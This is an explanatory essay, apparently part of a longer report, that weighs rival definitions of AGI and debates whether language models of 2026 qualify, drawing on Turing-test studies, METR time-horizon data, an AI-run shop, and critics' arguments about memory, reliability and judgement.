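Generality is relative, but some cases are clear. A calculator is narrow for any realistic set of tasks, and a system that did well on every set people proposed would be general for practical purposes. The disputes are about systems that count as general under some choices of tasks, standard or averaging method but not others.

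### The definitions compared

| Definition | What it counts | What it leaves out | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Expected reward in all computable environments, mostly simple ones | Computing costs and relevance to human life | It gives a score with no threshold, and nobody can compute the score exactly |
| Chollet's efficiency | How little knowledge and practice a system needs to acquire new skills | The usefulness of skills it already has | Learning as wide a range of new tasks as people do, as efficiently, with training included |
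| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous performance at paid work | Unpaid work and how the system learns | Better results than people at most paid work, with "most" defined in advance |
| The reported 2023 Microsoft test | Ability to generate profit | Breadth of ability | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| Emerging AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks at the level of an unskilled person | Physical tasks | Met by ChatGPT in 2023, according to Morris and colleagues |
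| Competent AGI | The same range at the median of skilled adults | Physical tasks | Median skilled performance on most of an agreed, broad set of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Ten abilities, up to the level of a well-educated adult | Physical skills, economic value and ability above that level | Full marks in all ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Rank among people in ten faculties | Speed, and what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do | No official pass mark; a rank above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each |

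## The argument that present models already qualify

Seven months before Brockman and Huang made their announcements, four academics had already argued that AGI exists, and they gave a definition and reasons. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, concluded that the large language models of February 2026 were generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their argument has four premises:

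1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of mental ability. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We infer that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, because it best explains their behaviour. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best language models do things that would be more than enough evidence in a person.

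If all four are true, the best language models have general intelligence.

Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes their essay at length. They therefore rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

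According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because hardly any people reach it.

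### What the Turing test showed

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they would be in a version where a man pretends to be a woman. The figures of five minutes and 70%, which people often take as the pass mark, come from his separate prediction about machines in about the year 2000.

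In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the person. Guessing would produce 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
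|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a page of instructions to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much. With it, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the actual person in nearly three games out of four. They usually recognised ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, as a machine, so they weren't simply guessing.

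The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a study of fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5, which also reached at least 50%. Another worry was that the models had passed only in English and with American participants. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, for which models have much less training text.

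These results are good evidence that models can hold an adequate conversation, but they show little about depth. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so to pass, a model had to hide some of its ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model. Jones and Bergen regard how easily a prompt can change a model's behaviour as part of the model's flexibility, but they conclude that the test measures how human a system seems and does not directly measure intelligence.

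### Whether language requires general ability

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals were general in the topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages and instructions they could handle.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on the models' ability to follow instructions. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned for, but a language model can attempt any task that a user can describe. In their example, a user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "Love" and "hate" would be a correct answer, and the model's designers needn't have thought of the task. They compare these models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. Later computers were better in almost every way, but ENIAC was already general-purpose.

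Agüera y Arcas has since given a reason why training on text should produce general ability. He told Musser in September 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes everything else possible. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue "She left the ice cube in the sun, and an hour later it had", a system needs to know what heat does to ice. People write about almost everything they do, so a system that could predict all their writing would need very broad abilities.

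Musser objects that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning. The cases of brain damage also do not refute him, because they show that people can reason without language. A counterexample would have to master language without being able to reason.

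The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is a better counterexample. It shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee the abilities that would make prediction easy, though the comparison is loose because language is a much richer task than listing coordinates. Models were also fluent in 2023, long before they could add reliably in base 9.

The argument from language therefore supports the breadth of the models' abilities better than their level. That may be enough for Agüera y Arcas, who treats generality as separate from level of ability and counts even the first, barely articulate language models as general. Chen and colleagues defend a stronger claim, because they also require strong performance.

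### People as the clear example

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. Some researchers doubt that anything so unified exists, even in people, but the essay sets this view aside as too far from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities. If so, the answer to whether AI has it would be partly yes and partly no.

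This objection is about the concept, so no test result can settle it. It matters because abilities tend to go together in people. If a woman solves PhD-level physics problems, we can safely assume she could also learn a simple video game, and calling her intelligent conveys that. The same assumption fails for models. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a long-standing mathematical conjecture when it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

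Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman abilities in others, and reject the idea that intelligence lies along a single line. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, accepts much of the essay's case but adds "jagged" to the name. Chen and colleagues can accept this unevenness, since they never required equal ability in every domain. But it means we can predict less about a model from the label "generally intelligent" than we can about a person.

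### Whether the essay redefines AGI

In the best-known reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that the essay weakens the term. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that success on a chosen set of tests was never enough.

The history only partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Goertzel's 2007 book did require an AGI to learn to solve new problems, but Gubrud's earlier definition was mostly about practical use. They also cite Legg and Hutter's formula, which has no threshold that a model must reach, and Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition is itself a fixed list of abilities.

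Their more important point, which doesn't depend on who used the word first, is that a system that does well only on familiar problems isn't general in any useful sense. Chen and colleagues don't dispute this, but they reject the factual claim that models merely recombine their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

Other critics would add requirements beyond breadth and depth, such as having a body. Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that Hawking still had a body and pursued his own goals. He thinks the real reason to require a body is that an intelligent system has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Software can supply some of that feedback. A model in a harness that runs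 its code and shows it which tests fail is adapting to its surroundings, though they are much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

Conner also finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change. Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the Oracle would not qualify. The disagreement is over which definition of AGI to use, and experiments can show only how autonomous a particular model is.

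Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they answer the objection that models learn inefficiently. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a single year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner would probably also master the next game first, and Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills.

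Another complaint is that the essay is inconsistent. It starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and later calls it anthropocentric to insist on tasks that involve movement. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the starting definition was itself based on human abilities. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by relying on breadth and depth instead of "almost all", but then they have no way to say how much of either is enough. Comparing a system with clear cases works for a calculator but helps less with language models, because they resemble people in some of the relevant ways and calculators in others.

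### Whether behaviour means the same in a machine

Most of the replies dispute the idea that we should infer intelligence from behaviour in machines as we do in people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but this doesn't show that a pigeon can reason flexibly about people.

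They also cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but they reached them differently. When the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty.

But the researchers found this difference by observing behaviour, since expressing confidence and withholding judgement are both behaviours. The result is a reason to use more probing tests, but it doesn't show that behaviour can never reveal the underlying process. It also applies only to the particular models tested, and newer ones might hesitate more.

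In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects more generally that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the thing in question came about. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin says it is likewise reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether they come from an unaided person or a computer. He cites a lookup table like Block's as proof that output alone is never enough.

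This is a serious problem for the essay's demand for equal standards. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who think AGI has arrived, accept a version of it. They write that a person who passes a law exam can usually handle many related questions, whereas a model may have been tuned to the types of question on the test. The same mark is therefore weaker evidence of legal ability in the model. GPT-4 solved old Codeforces problems but failed on new ones, which shows how much a model's performance can differ between familiar and new questions.

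Stricter standards can still be met. Testing models on new problems makes it less likely that they are recalling answers, and experiments on a model's internal states provide evidence that observers of human behaviour rarely have. When researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed to Sacramento. Maudlin's principle requires us to count this evidence about how the model produced its answer, as well as the answer itself.

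*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a shorter letter to *Nature*, goes further and argues that the essay is wrong to treat language models as black boxes comparable to people. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but people built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. On this view, evidence of AGI would have to show that a system's known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

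The weakness of this argument is that "token prediction" describes both a model that has memorised "Austin" and one that works out the state first. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

Vannacci's standard also rules out any physical system that science comes to understand. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, the same rule would imply that people weren't intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people count in any case because we got the concept of intelligence from them, but that gives no reason to exclude a machine. No future result could answer Vannacci's objection, because a better model would still have a known mechanism.

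Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects what he calls functionalism, the theory he sees behind the essay. He describes it as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that engineers now train models to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as evidence of thought is circular. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law is a further step.

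The charge of circularity is strongest for the Turing test, because training on human writing is bound to make a model sound human, and much weaker where the result can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of a proof in Lean. He is mainly concerned with tasks that have no such check. A model can write comforting words to a lonely person without providing any company, or write about police brutality without having experienced it.

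Philosophers often use "functionalism" for a different view, in which a mental state is defined by what it does inside the system as well as by its effect on behaviour. Block's lookup machine refutes the theory Salvaggio describes but not this one, because the machine has no internal states that play the role of beliefs or inferences. Chen and colleagues could therefore defend their conclusion with evidence from inside the models instead of relying on behaviour alone. That evidence is incomplete and comes mostly from smaller models and simpler tasks than the ones in their expert tier.

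Two further views depend on what the words "think" and "intelligent" imply. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do. Chen and colleagues can accept that, because their definition doesn't require human-like thinking. Salvaggio worries that people will take "AGI" to mean a system that is aware of what it knows. Masley argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026) that most thinking and understanding don't depend on consciousness, and he doesn't claim that models have experiences. If he is right, the public's mistake would be a reason to explain the term carefully, but not evidence against the claim that present models qualify.

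### Claims that later models overtook

The remaining premise is about what models can do, so objections to it can go out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued early in 2026 that developers trained models on benchmarks or close imitations of them, which produced high scores but disappointing results elsewhere. In one medical study they cite, models often gave the right answer even when key information was missing, which suggests they hadn't been using it. Small changes to the questions also made the models unreliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models had no lasting goals, struggled with long reasoning, and needed people to set tasks and correct the results.

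The evidence at the time favoured the critics on unfamiliar problems. A month after the essay appeared, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring rule and the harness partly explain the low score, but models that spring also treated new games as familiar ones. By November several models scored above 97%. Models can now handle new rules, at least in small games with exact feedback. Developers may have trained them on similar games, however, so critics can still argue that the models were taught to the test.

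The critics' remarks about mathematics have held up less well. They acknowledged that models had solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, but said that some such problems stay open because they are obscure, and that the solutions mainly recombined existing techniques. But the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, and Claude's long proof of VP ≠ VNP is hard to reconcile with the claim that models struggle with long reasoning. The complaint about recombination would also apply to much human mathematics.

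The point about dependence on people has held up best, since Alpöge spent months guiding the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus adds that Alpöge and Claude had help from Lean and from the more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had added to Mathlib over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, an astonishing feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. The comparison may turn out to be right about the method, but it fits the system less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and holds conversations.

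### The superhuman tier after the autumn of 2026

Chen and colleagues judged that the models available in February could not make revolutionary discoveries. In mathematics, that judgement held for about nine months, until the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when we realised that AI had overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". In September, Goertzel had told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't have done himself, only faster. Nobody could claim that they would have been able to produce the Riemann proof themselves.

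But the tier refers to scientific discovery, and the case is much weaker outside mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate theory of quantum gravity and a proposed way to define the Standard Model of particle physics among November's results. A proof checker can't establish whether a theory describes nature.

Some philosophers deny that the proof is a real advance even in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, follow and learn from, and they say 17 million lines of code don't meet that definition. This objection is about the concept of proof, but later work could still answer it if someone writes a version that mathematicians can understand. The objection also doesn't change the fact that the hypothesis is true, which nobody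 knew before November.

The essay's conclusion does not depend on models reaching the superhuman tier. Success at that tier is very strong evidence that models have depth in mathematics. It also refutes the claim that they must fail on any problem whose solution isn't in their training data, but it adds little evidence that their abilities are broad.

It also causes a problem for the tiers. Chen and colleagues present them as increasingly demanding evidence, and for people the order makes sense, because anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also hold a conversation and remember it the next day. But a model can reach the superhuman tier in one subject without the abilities that we would take for granted in such a person, so those abilities need separate tests.

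## What "early" means and which abilities are missing

Someone who calls a language model an early AGI may mean that it already has some of the abilities AGI requires, that systems of the same kind will develop into full AGI, or that the period of AGI has begun. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, because each depends on different evidence.

To show that a model has AGI in part, researchers need a list of the required abilities and a measure of how many the model has. Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 57% for GPT-5 and DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" level both support this kind of claim. A forecast that such models will grow into AGI also needs a reason to expect that improving present methods will produce the missing abilities. Only later events can show whether the period of AGI has begun. If AGI arrived in 2050 by an unrelated route, announcements in 2026 that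 the period had begun would look mistaken, however impressive the models were.

The *Sparks* paper argued mainly that GPT-4 had AGI in part, and left open whether the rest would take a new approach.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, compared the field's optimism to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets closer with every branch, but this progress is no evidence that the climber will arrive, because the method stops working at the top of the tree. Rising benchmark scores could similarly mislead people about whether language models are on the way to general intelligence.

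The first aeroplanes are the usual counterexample. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and in 1919 two British airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic. The Wrights' machine was an early form of long-distance transport, although it couldn't carry anyone a useful distance. Engineers could fix its main faults, such as a weak engine, without giving up wings and propellers.

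However, no improvement to wings and propellers would have taken an aeroplane to the moon, because both need air. Whether language models are more like the tree or the aeroplane therefore depends on what they still lack. Reasoning training greatly reduced GPT-4's weakness in planning while keeping the same kind of network, which is an encouraging precedent. But the training method was new, so people who agree about what happened can still disagree about whether "the same kind of system" achieved it.

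### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Brockman was describing a period, and he left the final judgment to hindsight. His personal view that AGI was already here and Jensen Huang's claim that it had arrived were stronger, and neither describes Astra as early or incomplete.

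Their colleagues were less sure. About a week earlier, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way. In giving a percentage, Chen assumed that the route to AGI is known and its length can be measured, which is the assumption Dreyfus attacked.

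Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good test of whether Astra matches people in every ability, but a system could fail it and still be partly AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason not to say confidently that Astra isn't AGI.

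AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. OpenAI's figures ranged from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests don't share a common scale, so the range is only a rough sign that Astra's abilities are uneven. The gaps in the evidence are more informative. AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

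### Ten tasks

The comparison also includes the ten tasks from a bet made in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, ask whether AI can do the following:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
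4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
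9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even at those stakes, so he was very confident. The bet doesn't allow a completely separate system for each task, but it allows some tailoring if that takes no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task.

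By December 2026 the evidence was strongest for games and proofs. Several models scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark consists of small puzzles on a grid, and "almost any new video game" covers much more. Claude translated its own proof of VP ≠ VNP into Lean, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Three of the ten tasks involve a prize, so an AI can't complete eight without producing an outstanding book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly anyone ever does. Completing eight would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but completing only seven would be weak evidence against it.

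### Memory and learning after training

A model can use new information that is in its context, in notes outside the model, or in its weights.

A model can use information in its context immediately, so a user who explains a house style at the start of a conversation can expect the model to follow it a minute later. But context is limited, and a job that produces 50,000 tokens of messages and documents a day fills a million-token window in 20 working days. The harness then has to drop or summarise something before it is clear what will matter next month.

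Notes have no such limit. The harness saves text in a file or database and later copies the relevant parts back into the context, which is how chatbots "remember" a user's job or diet between conversations. This works only if the model writes down the information that will matter later and the software finds it when it is needed. Notes also suit facts better than skills, since a pianist can write down every correction a teacher makes and still play badly.

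When a model learns through changes to its weights, what it learns can affect all its work without taking up any context. Updating the weights continuously while people use the model, which researchers call continual learning, is much harder than training it before release. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from every conversation could also learn users' mistakes, or learn one customer's secrets and reveal them to another.

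The main commercial systems therefore rely on context and notes. Astra, for example, invented a useful shorthand for each game in ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu points out that it discarded the shorthand afterwards and so accumulated nothing from one task to the next. Bubeck thought GPT-4 lacked memory and learning, and notes have supplied some of the memory but little of the learning.

Perhaps better notes and longer context will be enough, and this gap is like the Wrights' weak engine. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same job for three months, fixing its weights but letting it keep notes, and measuring whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

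### Reliability over long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their typical time becomes the length of each task. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

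p / (1 − p) = (H / t)ᵏ

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 90% at about 9 minutes and 99% at about half a minute. The last figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

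Later models have longer horizons, but these shrink at least as much when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Huxiu reports that its horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes at 80%. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the drop is still five- to tenfold, the best models' 80% horizon would be roughly three to five hours.

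The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the range where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon considerably.

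A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it never does. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it reliably completes could rely on it for those far more than the average suggests. People fail at some of these tasks too, so the drop in task length when 80% success is required doesn't by itself show that a model falls short of human ability. A fair comparison would need people's success rates on tasks of each length.

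Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's data on its own research gives lower figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

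Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the exponential charts. He calculates that METR's trend, extrapolated to September, gives a best 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. When he compared estimates for the same models, the gap fell to 33-fold.

Part of Naam's gap probably comes from the extrapolation, because METR itself measured about 27 hours only at 50% success, and did so two months later. Some of OpenAI's tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in five has no solution, no agent can succeed at more than 80%. Even so, 46% success on tasks of a few hours is far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Models are evidently much less reliable in a working laboratory than on tasks built for testing.

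### Judgement in open-ended work

A shop in San Francisco is an example of what can go wrong when nobody defines the task. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, signed a three-year lease on the space and let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a company blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, which runs on Claude models, had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit.

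Luna designed the shop, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It stocked candles, granola bars, honey and what *When an AI agent opens a new store* describes as a random collection of books. Early revenue was $2,000, and the shop lost $62,000 over its first four months. Huxiu blames poor judgement, such as falling behind on the rent and approving leave without question.

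Andon Labs' co-founder Backlund said that Luna could do each task individually, such as buying stock and setting prices, but that "a strategic element" might be missing. The first dismissal of an employee fits his description. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Luna had issued repeated warnings before it recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, links the case to agents' difficulty acting without a direct prompt. A manager can respond to each late arrival with a message, but has to notice unprompted when the pattern has become a problem.

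We can't tell from one shop how much of the loss was Luna's fault. Many new shops lose money, the founders had doubted Luna's forecast of a profit within three months, and no human manager ran a similar shop with the same budget. Luna's forgetting the policy is better evidence of a weakness, because a competent manager would have remembered it whether or not the shop had customers.

Results are similar when models do research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. They reviewed the literature,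 wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Reinforcement learning helps to explain the difference. A program can quickly score thousands of attempts at a proof, but a bad choice of research topic may not become obvious for a year. Progress could therefore stop at judgement, though there are signs that models are improving there too. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and delivered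 a site. The newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. This shows that Astra can ask a sensible question, but OpenAI chose the example, so we can't tell from it how often Astra does so.

### Data and physical skill

Models still need far more data than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, while someone who heard 30,000 words a day would have heard about 200 million by the age of 18. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since children also see and touch things, and evolution shaped their brains for learning. Once trained, a model can learn quickly. Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. But models are still inefficient learners if training counts as part of learning, as Chollet thinks it does.

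None of these results shows that a model can cook, fix a pipe or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Luna needed human staff to do its physical work. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet so that it wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. Whether this gap should count against calling these models early AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill from theirs, while the coffee test mainly measures it.

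### Whether present methods will be enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that most researchers were not confident in the aeroplane comparison. It is weaker evidence about what will happen, partly because respondents had to interpret "current approaches" themselves. Someone who took the phrase to mean training larger models on more text could have answered "unlikely" and still expected a great deal from reinforcement learning.

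The survey also predates most of the results described here. Some forecasters have since changed their minds, though their reasons have not always held up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

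AI may also speed up the search for whatever is missing. METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check these findings well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

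If the finding is right, language models could help researchers invent a different kind of system that learns continually and has better judgement. Dreyfus would then have been right that the original method couldn't reach the goal, but Brockman could still be right about when the AGI period began.

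## How a limited general capability can change an economy

A company that wants a language model to process its invoices needs to know whether the model can do the task, what it costs to run and check, and how much the company would have to reorganise to use it. It doesn't need to know whether the model is AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but such a system would change little if it cost more than the people it outperformed. A much weaker system could have a large effect on the economy if it was cheap and millions of people used it every day.

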